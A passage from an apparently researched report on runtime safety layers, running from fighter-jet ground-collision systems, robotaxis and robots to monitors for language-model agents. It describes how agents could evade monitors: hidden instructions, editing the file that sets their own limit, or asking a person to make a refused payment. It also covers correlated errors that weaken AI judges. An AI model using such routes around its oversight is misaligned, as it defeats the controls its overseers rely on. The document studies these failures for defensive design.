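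Skoog ranks preventing collisions third among the design priorities for Auto GCAS, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. If the system can't verify its attitude readings, for example, it disables itself, because a recovery based on wrong readings could fly the aircraft into the ground. It also has to avoid impeding pilots because they turn off systems that keep interfering. These priorities mean that Auto GCAS will miss some crashes, but the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that it can prevent 98 percent of ground collisions.

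Engineers tested the system by having pilots dive at real terrain. They measured the margin as the number of seconds a pilot would have left to recover manually if the system failed to act. The margin was at least 4 seconds in the first runs and as little as 1.5 seconds in later ones. An earlier version on a research F-16 had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries over 22 years and saved that aircraft from a crash in 1995.

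### The May 2016 rescue and the count of saves

On 5 May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. At about his instructor's third radio call of "two recover", Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student woke during the manoeuvre and began pulling up too. He later told Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, that he hadn't had the tunnel vision that usually warned him.

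The most recent count is 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave it in December 2026 when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page lists 12 pilots and 11 F-16s. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s.

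Counting a save means judging what would have happened without the system. Popular Science reports two more cases in which pilots passed out, woke during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. The Air Force credits the system with saving both. That seems reasonable, since the aircraft were diving a few thousand feet up with unconscious pilots, but nobody can know whether either pilot would have woken in time without it.

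The FAA VAIL Project goes further and states that F-16s have had no such collisions since the system was installed. That can be true only of aircraft with the system fitted and working, because an F-16 of the Thunderbirds display team hit the ground in April 2018, killing its pilot, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation*. Taiwan was still waiting for the system when one of its F-16s crashed into the sea in January 2026, and then pressed the U.S. Air Force to speed up the work, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

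### A dive without a warning

A fatal crash in Michigan in December 2020 shows why Auto GCAS uses a map and where it might still fail. The pilot became disoriented in cloud at night and entered a dive. His F-16 did not have Auto GCAS, only an older function meant to warn of the ground in such a dive, using a radar altimeter on the aircraft's belly. The altimeter can't track the ground in an extreme attitude like his, so he would have received no warning, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021).

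The aircraft still had room to recover when it was at 7,500 feet in a 45-degree dive, because an immediate 7 g pull would have used about 2,000 feet. The pilot pulled an estimated 4 g at most, and the dive steepened to about 90 degrees.

Auto GCAS reads terrain heights from its map, so it does not need to detect the ground, but it does need the aircraft's position and orientation. On that flight the GPS was not tracking any satellites, and the pilot had been trying to realign the inertial navigation system in the air. A system designed to put "do no harm" first might well have disabled itself.

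### False interventions, and a human controller

The evidence on false interventions is anecdotal. A pilot in a test squadron told Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, that the squadron had three unnecessary pull-ups in 1,000 flying hours. At that rate, 600 aircraft each flying 200 hours a year would have about 360 false interventions a year, compared with roughly one save. Test flying is unusual, so the fleet's real rate could be quite different. Even 360 might be acceptable, because a false pull-up usually wastes a few seconds and the pilot can override it. Another pilot the site quoted found false pull-ups easy to recognise and cancel. MCAS was far more dangerous when it acted falsely, because it repeatedly pushed the nose down.

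The unverified controller that Auto GCAS guards is a human pilot. The system uses no information about how the pilot makes decisions, so it could in principle guard a neural network too. But pilots try hard to avoid hitting the ground, so the system rarely has to intervene. It might have to intervene far more often for a learned controller, perhaps in states that no test pilot ever tried.

### Learned agents in the X-62A

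The closest test with a learned controller uses the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft and carry experimental software. In 2023 and 2024, AI agents flew it in close-range mock combat against an F-16 with a human pilot, according to *USAF Demonstrates AI-Controlled Fighter Intercepts* (Bailey, 2026).

The agents flew under two safeguards. The aircraft's computers would hand control back to a safety pilot if the aircraft crossed preset limits, and the safety pilots on board could also disengage the agent. DARPA, the US defence research agency that ran the project, said in 2024 that the pilots had not needed to do so during the dogfights. It did not say how often the automatic limits had ended a run.

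The project had made 21 test flights by September 2023. Even if none of them had needed an intervention, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give only a 50 percent chance that the next 21 would need none either. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period. A safety layer is meant in large part to allow such quick revisions to a controller, but the revisions also make the early flights weak evidence about the later agents.

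Later flights gave the agents harder tasks. In late 2025, an agent built by Lockheed Martin evaded a simulated missile, according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026). Army Recognition reports that the agent commanded the control surfaces and thrust directly while staying within structural and handling limits. In August, DefenseScoop (2026) reported flights in which an agent used live infrared data to intercept a real T-38 jet. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data, which lacks many of the perception errors an agent would encounter in service. Intervention counts for these later flights do not seem to be public.

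### Two driving systems in one car

Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz use a similar design in a production car, the Mercedes CLA. A learned system does most of the driving, and a conventional rule-based system runs beside it. At a trade show in January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a third program chooses between them based on its confidence that the learned system can handle the situation. If that confidence is too low, the conventional system takes over.

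This resembles Simplex, except that a Simplex monitor checks whether the fallback could still recover from the next state, regardless of the learned controller's confidence. A test based on confidence can fail when the learned system assigns high confidence to a wrong output, unless the conventional system can also reject an unsafe path.

The CLA earned five stars in 2025 from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, which also stages emergencies to test automatic braking. These tests measure the finished car, so they don't isolate the second driving system's contribution. They also don't measure how often control passes between the two systems in traffic, or how often it should have passed but didn't. The driver has to supervise throughout, so an alert driver may correct an error that both systems missed.

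### The Cruise crash

Robotaxis have no driver to take over, so their fallback must reach a safe state by itself. A common choice is to pull over and stop. On 2 October 2023, this manoeuvre seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco.

A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but ran into her, then stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to clear the lane. The car dragged her forward about 20 feet, reaching nearly 8 mph. It came to a final stop only when the software detected abnormal movement in a wheel.

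Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that her feet and lower legs had been visible to one side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them.

Pulling over is a sensible fallback after most minor collisions, because a car left in a traffic lane can cause another crash. It was unsafe here because the car's model of its surroundings did not include the person trapped underneath. A proof that the path to the kerb was clear would not have covered that person. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after more kinds of collision. That is better for anyone trapped underneath, but it is wrong on a railway crossing. A car with more than one possible fallback needs to perceive enough of the situation to choose between them.

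The crash also shows a problem with relying on companies to report their own crashes. Cruise's first report to federal regulators left out the dragging. The company later admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

### Why a walking robot can't just switch off

A factory robot arm bolted to the floor usually has a simple fallback. Cutting the power and applying the brakes stops it where it is. A two-legged robot balances by constantly adjusting its motors, so cutting its power makes it fall.

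By a rough calculation, a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall that starts to topple from a lean of 3 degrees hits the ground in about 1.4 seconds, with its top moving at about 7 m/s (16 mph). A robot would fall differently because its knees would buckle, but tens of kilograms of metal landing on someone can injure them badly. On stairs, the robot could also keep falling.

Machinery standards distinguish between cutting power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first. A walking robot generally needs a controlled stop, for example stepping to a stable stance and crouching before switching off. This takes time and space, as well as working motors, balance sensors and a balance controller, which may itself be a trained network. The fault that triggered the stop may have disabled one of these, so a designer can't assume that this fallback is independent of the controller it replaces.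 Stopping is easier for a four-legged robot because it can often just lie down.

### Learned robot policies under a filter

Many learned policies for robot arms now turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into movements. The arm has to touch things to do its job, so a safety rule can't forbid all contact, and how hard the arm may press depends on the object.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) combines a policy of this kind with a learned model that predicts the results of several possible movements. A fixed shield then removes any movement that breaks that robot's limits, and the learned model can't override it. If no movement remains, the robot works through a list of fallbacks: it stops, backs up to an earlier state, searches again for a plan, and finally asks a person to take over.

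Across 600 simulated episodes, adding the learned predictions raised task success by 7 percentage points compared with the shield alone. The share of collisions that the predictor missed fell from 21 to 14 percent. Zhong and colleagues describe this as "at matched recall", which is puzzling because recall is normally 100 percent minus the share missed. A predictor that misses one collision in seven is useful for choosing between movements but far too weak to be the safety layer, and they do not use it as one. They measured computing speed on the chips meant for real robots, but all the task results come from a simulator.

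*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider literature on robots that handle objects over many steps. It separates formal guarantees from statistical evidence and from experiments that merely went well. Formal support is weak for long tasks with a lot of physical contact, and there are too few safety benchmarks for them. A high success rate is not evidence of safety, because a robot can finish its task while doing something unsafe.

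Failures on real hardware can be quite different from those in a simulator. The outdoor drone trials mentioned earlier had 4 failures in 16 tests, which is a small sample, but the count includes every attempt. The Collins taxiing demonstrations did not come with such a count.

### Missing denominators

A count of saves is hard to interpret without the number of hours flown. In 2003, Pete Mapes, an Air Force physician and pilot, reviewed the case for Auto GCAS. The study he received did not include flying hours, and he told Air Combat Command that it "was not usable". The pattern became clear only after he checked the accident reports himself and obtained the flying hours.

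The same problem affects the system's results. It made 12 saves in about 12 years, or about one a year. If F-16s had hit the ground twice a year before the system arrived, it would still be wrong to conclude that the system prevents only half of these crashes. The fleet's size, flying hours and training may all have changed, and many F-16s flew without the system for part of those 12 years.

Makers of learned controllers could publish much better data, since their machines record nearly everything. The useful figures would be hours of operation, the number of interventions, how many were necessary, and how many dangerous situations the safety layer missed. A low intervention rate alone could mean either that the controller is good or that the monitor can't detect the danger, as with the F-16's ground warning over Michigan. To find out which interventions were necessary, a company can replay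 each one in simulation without the safety layer, much as Volvo did for the Tempe crash. The accuracy of the answer depends on how well the simulator predicts what the controller, and everyone around it, would have done next.

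## Whether the architecture fits general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI has no single job. A language model connected to tools, usually called an agent, might answer a customer's email, pay a supplier and change the code of a website within the same hour. Engineers can put a safety layer between the agent and its tools, just as they put one between a controller and its motors. Whether it protects as well depends on five premises:

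1. Engineers can state the harm in quantities that the monitor observes.
2. Judging an action is simpler than choosing it.
3. A safe fallback always exists.
4. The monitor gets its information separately from the controller.
5. The controller can neither alter the monitor nor persuade it.

The F-16's ground-collision system comes close to meeting most of these conditions, which are harder to meet for an office agent. For the F-16, the harm is reaching the height of the terrain, the monitor simulates one manoeuvre, and climbing away from the ground is nearly always safe.

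### A spending cap and a ban on fraud

Say the owner of a small company gives such an agent two rules. It must not spend more than $1,000 a month, and it must not defraud anyone.

A payment server can enforce the cap. Let s be the amount spent so far this month and p the proposed payment. The server accepts the payment only if

s + p ≤ 1,000

If it refuses, s stays the same. Spending starts the month within the limit and therefore stays within it. The proof is the same as the Simplex proof, with one number as the state and refusal as the fallback. It holds whether the agent is competent, confused or following instructions that a stranger hid in an email.

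The proof still depends on careful engineering. If the agent has spent $900 and submits two payments of $80 at the same moment, the server might check both against $900 and accept both, for a total of $1,060. To prevent this, the server has to check and record each payment in one step. Every payment also has to go through the server, including any made with a company card saved in a browser. Finally, the server has to count commitments as well as payments. Otherwise the agent could sign a contract for $1,200 without breaking the cap, and the company would later have to break either the cap or the contract.

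No comparable variable exists for fraud. An email that reads "Invoice attached, payment due Friday" is fraudulent if the company never did the work, but the text is the same either way. Like the monitor that can't detect what is behind a parked van, a guard that checks only the email must block every such invoice or let some fraudulent ones through. Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, prove more generally that a guard can accept exactly the right actions only if its observations distinguish the cases where an action is acceptable from those where it isn't.

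Signed delivery records would separate many honest invoices from false ones. But a rule against sending an invoice without a delivery record is much narrower than a ban on fraud, because the agent could still hide a defect or impersonate a supplier. Engineers can add a rule for each trick they think of, and each may be worth having, but the list would never be complete.

### Email, money and code

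Payments fit the premises best because each one has an amount, a recipient and a date. With code, a monitor can observe which files the agent changes, which servers its program contacts and whether the tests pass, but not a flaw that nobody has tested for. With email, a monitor can observe the recipient and attachments, but the harm usually depends on what the reader believes and does afterwards.

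Judging an action is simpler than choosing one when the check is a comparison, as with the cap, or a test of the finished product, as with Sha's sorted list, but not when the harm depends on context. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, describe an agent that has to free disk space and finds a folder called "active" among the backups. It takes the name to mean backups still in progress and deletes the contents, which are the database's only usable restore points. The agent had permission and the command was valid. To reject the command, a monitor would have to know what the folder contained and why that mattered, which is most of what the agent needed to know to choose well.

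The payment server keeps its own ledger, so its information is separate from the agent's. An email monitor often reads the same inbox as the agent, so a forged message can mislead both. Information can also go out of date. In Alglave and Cousot's main example, an agent helping a woman renew her passport checks her draft and records that it is ready. She then edits a required field. The successful check is still in the agent's context, but it applies to the old draft, so a guard has to confirm that the check is current.

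The agent also can't persuade the payment server, because the server doesn't take explanations as input. But an agent with access to the company's code might be able to edit the file that sets its own limit. If the monitor is a language model, text can mislead it. The attacks He and Yu expect include instructions hidden in a proposal or its evidence. An agent can also bypass the monitor by asking a person to act for it. For example, after the server refuses a payment, the agent could email a colleague who has a company card and ask them to make it.

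### Permissions, sandboxes, limits and reversible actions

The practical measures that follow from this don't require anyone to judge the agent's intentions. The simplest is to withhold a permission. An agent that can only draft emails can't send a fraudulent one itself, although a busy employee may still approve one without reading it properly.

A sandbox, a closed environment for running programs, limits what code can affect. A faulty program that runs on a copy of the data with no network connection can damage only the copy. This protection ends when somebody installs the program on the live website, so installation needs a separate check.

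Transaction limits should cover totals as well as single actions, for the same reason that MCAS needed a limit on repeated movements. A limit of $50 per payment still allows $5,000 in 100 payments. With a limit of $200 a day and a review every Friday, the agent can misspend at most $1,400 between reviews. The owner can choose that maximum without knowing anything about the model.

Making actions reversible enlarges the safe set because people can recover from mistakes that would otherwise be permanent. For example, a server can keep deleted files for 30 days or hold payments overnight. This works only if someone notices the mistake in time and the agent can't empty the store of deleted files. It works poorly for information, because a recipient who has read a confidential attachment can't be made to forget it.

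### When refusing or stopping does harm

Most guards for language models have only one fallback, refusal. Refusing a payment keeps spending under the cap but may leave the company's insurance unpaid. Stopping in the middle of a task is worse. If an agent moving a database has deleted the old copy before finishing the new one, halting it leaves the company without a complete copy. A better order is to copy the database, check the copy, switch to it and only then delete the original, so that the agent can stop safely after every step.

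In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of stopping in a simulator where language models steered a vehicle around obstacles. They compared their own guard, which takes over and steers, with one that ended the run when it flagged a command. The second guard was trained to flag commands that would cause a collision at the next step. It had the lowest failure rate because ending the run prevents a crash in the simulator, though a real car at speed can't avoid one this way. But with this guard, the vehicle reached its goal no more often than without a guard.

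Adding a recovery controller to the flagging guard barely helped, because the guard detected danger only one step ahead, which was often too late to avoid it. In the terms used for cars and drones, it checked the constraint set rather than the safe set.

A shopping experiment in the same paper shows the benefit of recovery. The agent had to bring a cart under $50 by removing at most five items before checkout. The new guard succeeded with 7 of 8 starting carts, as did the much larger GPT-4o, while an unguarded small model succeeded with 5. A payment server could enforce the $50 limit in all eight cases with one comparison, but if the agent failed to get the cart under $50, the server would refuse the purchase. The sensible design uses both, with the learned guard making refusals rarer.

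### Rules enforced around software agents

Some safety layers check an agent's planned actions against written rules. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes two. GuardAgent turns safety requirements into code that rejects or changes unsafe actions before the agent carries them out. VeriGuard first verifies a policy offline, then checks each action against it. Both give clearer guarantees than filters that scan text for harmful content, but someone has to write precise requirements, which gets harder as the agent's range of tasks grows.

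He and Yu's system is for agents that manage cloud servers. It separates the power to approve a change from the power to make it:

1. The agent submits a proposed change with the evidence it used.
2. The system scores the possible consequences and selects two, four or seven reviewers, more for riskier changes. These are language models of different kinds, with roles such as security auditor or database administrator.
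3. Each reviewer works in a sandbox. It can read relevant system data, which the system fetches independently of the agent, but it can't change anything.
4. The reviewers sign their votes. Some roles can veto a change.
5. A separate gate, which alone can make changes, checks the signatures and confirms that the right reviewers voted.

He and Yu prove that no change goes through without a valid set of votes, provided that the gate controls every route and its keys stay secret. They do not claim to prove that approved changes are safe. That part they estimated on invented scenarios, including 120 unsafe ones that they ran five times each:

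| Check | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent reviews its own plan | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The mixed panel gave about 2 approvals in 600 trials (roughly 0.3 percent), with a typical delay of 1.5 to 4 seconds. In a simulation where the reviewers' failures were fully correlated, the approval rate rose to 8.4 percent.

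The fixed rules did badly because they received only the structured request, without the surrounding evidence, so missing information explains part of the gap. The system's developers, He and Yu, also wrote the scenarios from templates and decided which changes counted as unsafe. The ranking is plausible, but the results don't justify expecting 0.3 percent on a live network.

### Filters for conversations and robots

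A series of individually harmless messages can lead to harm. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of a child who asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. The chatbot tells the child to take a bowl and, a few messages later, to put it in the microwave. If the bowl is metal, it could start a fire. A filter that looks ahead would change the earlier message to ask for a microwave-safe bowl.

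Bajcsy and Fisac adapt Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to this problem, with the person in the role of the worst possible disturbance:

V(z) = max over AI policies, min over human behaviour, minₜ l(zₜ)

Here z is the AI's internal picture of the conversation and the world, and l is again the safety margin. As in Simplex, the filter lets a message through only if the fallback could still keep the conversation safe afterwards.

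Their theorem assumes the usual safe starting point and accurate monitor, and also that the person's behaviour stays within a specified range. This range is difficult to choose because if it includes a child who knowingly ignores the advice and uses the metal bowl, the chatbot may be unable to help with popcorn at all.

The theorem also guarantees something narrower than safety in the ordinary sense, which is that the AI will stay out of states it would itself classify as harmful. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that a chatbot might make a racist remark and never detect its effect on the person. They suggest building the list of harms from designers' rules, the model's existing common sense, users' corrections and signs in a user's behaviour. Their evidence that a model has the necessary common sense was a few exchanges with GPT-4.

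Pandya and colleagues, in a project that Bajcsy and Fisac also led, built a working guard based on this theory. The guard is a small language model trained on the outcomes of simulated runs. When it steered alone, it reached the goal in 77 percent of runs and failed in 19 percent. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, failed in 59 percent. But the guard recognised only 56 percent of the commands from which it would fail to recover. It also needs a simulator that reports harm reliably, and nobody has one for fraud.

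Results were weaker when the guard could only advise a simulated driver. Its advice cut failures from 55 to 25 percent with an ordinary driver, but only from 68 to 57 percent with one who ignored advice unless it sounded urgent. The researchers had given the guard the correct move, so the remaining failures came from the difficulty of acting through the driver.

Ramnauth and colleagues have used a related design with people. Their observer scores each proposed reply before the user receives it. For example, a reply to a frustrated user might need an empathy score of at least 0.50, with a tolerance of 0.05. A reply scoring 0.47 would then pass, but one scoring 0.21 would go back to the model with an explanation. After a set number of attempts, the system can use a prepared reply.

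Ramnauth and colleagues deployed versions of their system in a robot that makes small talk, one that trains autistic adults at home, and one that helps upset children calm down at school. In the homes, the most important safe action was often to leave people alone, for instance when they had visitors. At the school, the robot sometimes had to interrupt a child. They claim no absolute guarantee, because a rule about empathy is only as reliable as the software that measures empathy, and the rule can fail without any sign.

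Robotics researchers are trying to widen the range of harms that safety filters can prevent in a similar way. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a system by Feng, Zhang and Bansal in which a language model turns a spoken or written instruction into a formal safety rule. A predictive filter then enforces the rule using a 3D map of nearby objects. The paper's own method instead trains one filter that takes the instruction directly. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) covers spills, which are hard to write as equations, and reports success on real hardware. It leaves theoretical and statistical guarantees to future work.

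### Bloomfield and Rushby's graded answer

Bloomfield and Rushby give different answers for three kinds of AI.

When AI has one specific function, such as screening loan applications, engineers can list the hazards, derive requirements and then use many of the methods that work for vehicles. Ordinary software can check some outputs, including plans, schedules and program code, regardless of how the AI produced them. A lender can test for bias by running an application again with a different race or gender. Checks fail when the output is too original for the checking tool, as when an AI designs a lopsided aircraft that the simulator can't handle. Many of these systems need only modest assurance because their failures don't threaten lives.

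The hazards of general-purpose AI depend on how it is used, which the developer doesn't know. A guard on a model that rewrites text can't tell whether the model is helping someone write in a second language or hide plagiarism. Guardrails inside the model also rely on the model's own understanding of the situation, so Bloomfield and Rushby see no good case for calling them independent. They recommend external guards, built once the application is known, and want model developers to provide ways to connect them. They expect these guards to provide only weak assurance, since the guards will often contain AI too.

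They don't expect better training to remove the need for guards, and use an example from Koopman to explain why. A system with 100 serious faults that each appear once in 100 million uses will fail about once in a million uses. A system with 100,000 serious faults that each appear once in 100 billion uses will fail at the same rate. After a billion uses, developers will have seen nearly all of the 100 faults but only about 1 percent of the 100,000.

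The third kind is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly every task. Harm may come from a system that works as intended, or from one that sets its own goals. A guard would have to interpret plans based on concepts that people don't share. Bloomfield and Rushby consider guarding such systems infeasible, so they turn to resilience, the ability to notice a failure, limit the damage and recover. They want governments and citizens' groups to monitor the effects of AI on society, and suggest measures such as antidotes and controls on weapon ingredients. They apply the same approach even to general-purpose AI only slightly more advanced than the models of 2025, because nobody foresaw the social harms of earlier computer systems.

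Resilience only works if society can survive the failure. Bloomfield and Rushby say it does not directly apply where the harm would be existential, irreversible or otherwise too serious to accept. For such systems, they would use resilience methods to detect near misses, so that people can impose controls before development or deployment reaches a critical stage. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) places the response to existential threats outside the AI system and gives "coordinated destructive resistance" as an example. Such resistance depends on people noticing the threat while they can still act together, so it is a much weaker protection than a verified fallback.

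### How much further designed limits might carry

Bajcsy and Fisac are more hopeful. They think increasingly capable AI models can supply the general picture of the world and the realistic predictions of human behavior that control theory has lacked. Proposals under the name "Guaranteed Safe AI" also aim for strong assurance, but Bloomfield and Rushby call them speculative.

Both camps accept the logic of the filter but disagree about whether a learned model of the world is reliable enough to support a guarantee. On present evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby have the stronger case, since Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem assumes an accurate monitor and the one that Pandya and colleagues trained missed 44 percent of unrecoverable commands. That monitor was a small model, and larger ones may do much better, but a high score in a simulator would not show that a monitor detects harms the simulator leaves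 out.

However, Bloomfield and Rushby's verdict on AGI does not seem to hold for narrow limits, such as a cap on payments. A payment cap does not depend on understanding the agent that makes the payments. It would bind a very capable agent as well as a weak one, as long as the agent could not break into the server that enforces the cap or find another source of money. Those conditions become harder to meet as agents improve, especially at finding flaws in software.

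### Which premises hold for which actions

| Action | Harm observable | Easy to judge | Safe fallback | Separate information | Monitor protected from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment under a cap | Yes | Yes | Usually, refuse | Yes, the server's ledger | Yes, if the agent can't change the server |
| Running code in a sandbox | Yes, for effects outside it | Yes | Yes, stop the program | Yes | Yes, if the sandbox has no gaps |
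| Deleting files that have a protected copy | Yes | Yes | Yes, restore them | Yes | Yes, if the agent can't reach the copy |
| Changing live servers | Partly | Often not | Depends on the stage of the task | Partly | Partly, if the reviewers are language models |
| Sending an email | Recipient yes, meaning no | No | Usually, keep it as a draft | Rarely | Not if the monitor can be misled by the text |
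| Advising a person | Rarely | No | Sometimes none | Rarely | Not if the monitor can be misled by the text |

Runtime assurance in the strict sense is available for the first three rows. For live servers, it can guarantee that a review happens, but not that the review is right. For email and advice, a designed layer can limit who receives messages and how many, but people or another model must judge their content.

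The rows also don't combine into a guarantee for the whole agent. An agent could read a customer list it has permission to read, run a harmless program that writes 500 letters, and send them from an approved account at an approved rate. If the letters ask for payment for work the company never did, the agent has committed fraud while staying within every limit.

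## Safety layers that are themselves learned

Nobody can write a rule that separates harmless emails and advice from harmful ones, so a person or a trained model has to judge them. Designers could write rules for drones and aircraft, but they also train parts of those safety layers because hand-written rules miss some dangerous cases and intervene in many safe ones.

Suppose a drone must stay inside a box of airspace, and a simple rule opens its parachute whenever it comes within 10 metres of the edge. The rule unnecessarily ends the flight of a drone moving slowly along the edge, while a drone pushed outwards by strong wind may still leave the box. Increasing the distance helps in strong wind but causes more unnecessary interventions when the drone is flying slowly along the edge.

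### Switches trained by reinforcement learning

Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a switch to replace this rule, using a simulated six-rotor drone. A conventional autopilot flew a planned route in random winds. Without a safety layer, the winds pushed the drone out of the box on about a quarter of flights. At each step, the switch could either leave the autopilot in control or end the mission by cutting the rotors and opening the parachute. It lost 1 point for leaving the box and a smaller amount, α, for opening the parachute. With α at 0.1, opening the parachute is worthwhile when the chance of leaving the box is above roughly 10 percent.

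The simulator tracked more than 250 variables, but the switch used only nine, including the distances to the edge, the drone's speed and the wind. For each action, it computed a weighted sum of the nine using learned weights, then chose the action with the higher sum. Across a range of settings, it gave a better trade-off between staying in the box and opening the parachute than the distance rule did.

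The learned switch still depended heavily on human design. Lazarus and colleagues chose the nine variables by hand, and their first attempts at training failed because the switch opened the parachute on every flight. A learning algorithm has to try actions at random, and opening the parachute can't be undone. With a 0.5 percent chance of opening it at each step, fewer than 1 percent of 1,000-step flights would reach the end. They solved this problem by starting the training from flights recorded with the distance rule.

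Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks with half a million to two million weights to act as the switch. In five simulated scenarios, cars or aircraft had to follow a leader without hitting it or, in some cases, obstacles. The paper compared the networks with two designed switches, one that simulated the main controller's path and one that computed every state it might reach. Both designed switches sometimes let a vehicle break the safety rule. The learned switch never did, even from starting positions it had not trained on, and it often left the main controller in charge for over 50 percent more of the time.

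The violations are weak evidence against designed switches in general. Outside the cruise-control scenario, both designed switches checked only whether the main controller was about to break a rule, not whether the fallback could still recover, which a proper Simplex monitor would check. In cruise control, where the designed switches did use a proper safe set, the learned switch had its largest advantage in how much it used the main controller.

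A learned switch can gain this advantage by learning how the main controller behaves. Suppose a drone has to fly through a short tunnel in which its parachute would not work. A Simplex monitor never lets the drone enter, because the fallback could not save it inside. A switch trained on thousands of flights may learn that the controller always gets the drone through safely, and so let it enter. But that decision depends on how this particular controller behaves. If the developer installs a new version that slows down in the tunnel, the switch may let the drone enter when it isn't safe, whereas the Simplex theorem holds for any controller.

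### What each design can still guarantee

Miller and colleagues also prove that a large enough penalty for breaking the rule makes the best switching policy a safe one, provided that a safe policy exists. For a machine that responds to each command in only one way, the penalty is

p = −r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

Here r_max is the largest reward for one step, n is the number of states, and γ is the discount factor, which makes each step count slightly less than the one before. A policy can earn at most r_max/(1 − γ), which is 200 points when r_max = 1 and γ = 0.995. If n is 400, the penalty is about 1,485 points, and discounting reduces it to 200 by step 400. An earlier crash subtracts more than 200 points, so no policy that crashes can end with a positive total.

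A realistic machine has far too many states for this formula, so Miller and colleagues replaced n with the length of a training run, which was 400 steps in most scenarios. The argument then covers only crashes within that time, and it applies only to the best policy, which training approximates. In two of the five scenarios, the reachability switch used the main controller more than the network did, which suggests that training had not found the best policy. The evidence for the networks' safety therefore comes from tests. The researchers tested the network after each of 20 rounds of training and kept the best performer among the versions that had stayed safe.

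Learned parts differ greatly in how much of the original guarantee survives:

| Learned part | What limits its mistakes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani's recovery controller | A monitor simulates its path before relying on it | The full safety theorem, if the model is accurate |
| Linear switch for the drone | Few enough weights to analyse, though nobody has reported a proof | Test results |
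| Neural switch for following a leader | Selection by testing | A theorem about the best policy, and test results for the network |
| Filter with a threshold fitted by conformal prediction | Examples held back from training | A limit on the average error rate, if new cases resemble the examples |
| Pandya and colleagues' language-model guard | Tests in a simulator | Test results |

The most useful design is in the first row, where a verified part determines whether to accept a learned part's output. Oh and colleagues' robot-car experiments support this, because only the filter that simulated the fallback prevented every violation.

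Engineers can also verify a network after training if it is small enough. The proof covers only one set of weights, so they must repeat it whenever they retrain the network. Lazarus and colleagues chose a linear switch instead of a deep network to make verification easier, but left the analysis of the whole system to future work.

### When one language model checks another

Monitors for language-model agents are often language models too, and far too large for such proofs. How much a monitor helps depends on how often it misses the agent's mistakes. If both models tend to fail on the same cases, that rate is higher than the monitor's average failure rate.

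Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. They used published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards:

| | First leaderboard | Second leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, when both were wrong | 42% | 60% |
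| Expected from random choice among wrong answers | 13% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Buying the monitor from a different company is therefore poor evidence that its errors are independent of the controller's.

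The same study tested models as judges. They overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake. They underrated stronger models because a judge that gets a question wrong will mark the correct answer as wrong.

Suppose a judge model approves an answer only when it would have given the same one. It is wrong on 20 percent of all four-choice questions, but on 50 percent of those the other model gets wrong. If the two models choose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both are wrong, the judge approves 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent of the other model's mistakes. If their errors were unrelated, it would approve only 0.2 × ⅓, or about 7 percent. The 20 and 50 percent figures are invented, because the rate of agreement on wrong answers doesn't show how often two models fail on the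 same question.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that takes both into account:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their errors were unrelated. For two models that are each right 90 percent of the time on ten-choice questions, chance agreement is about 81 percent. If they agree on 90 percent of the questions, κ is about 0.47. κ counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer.

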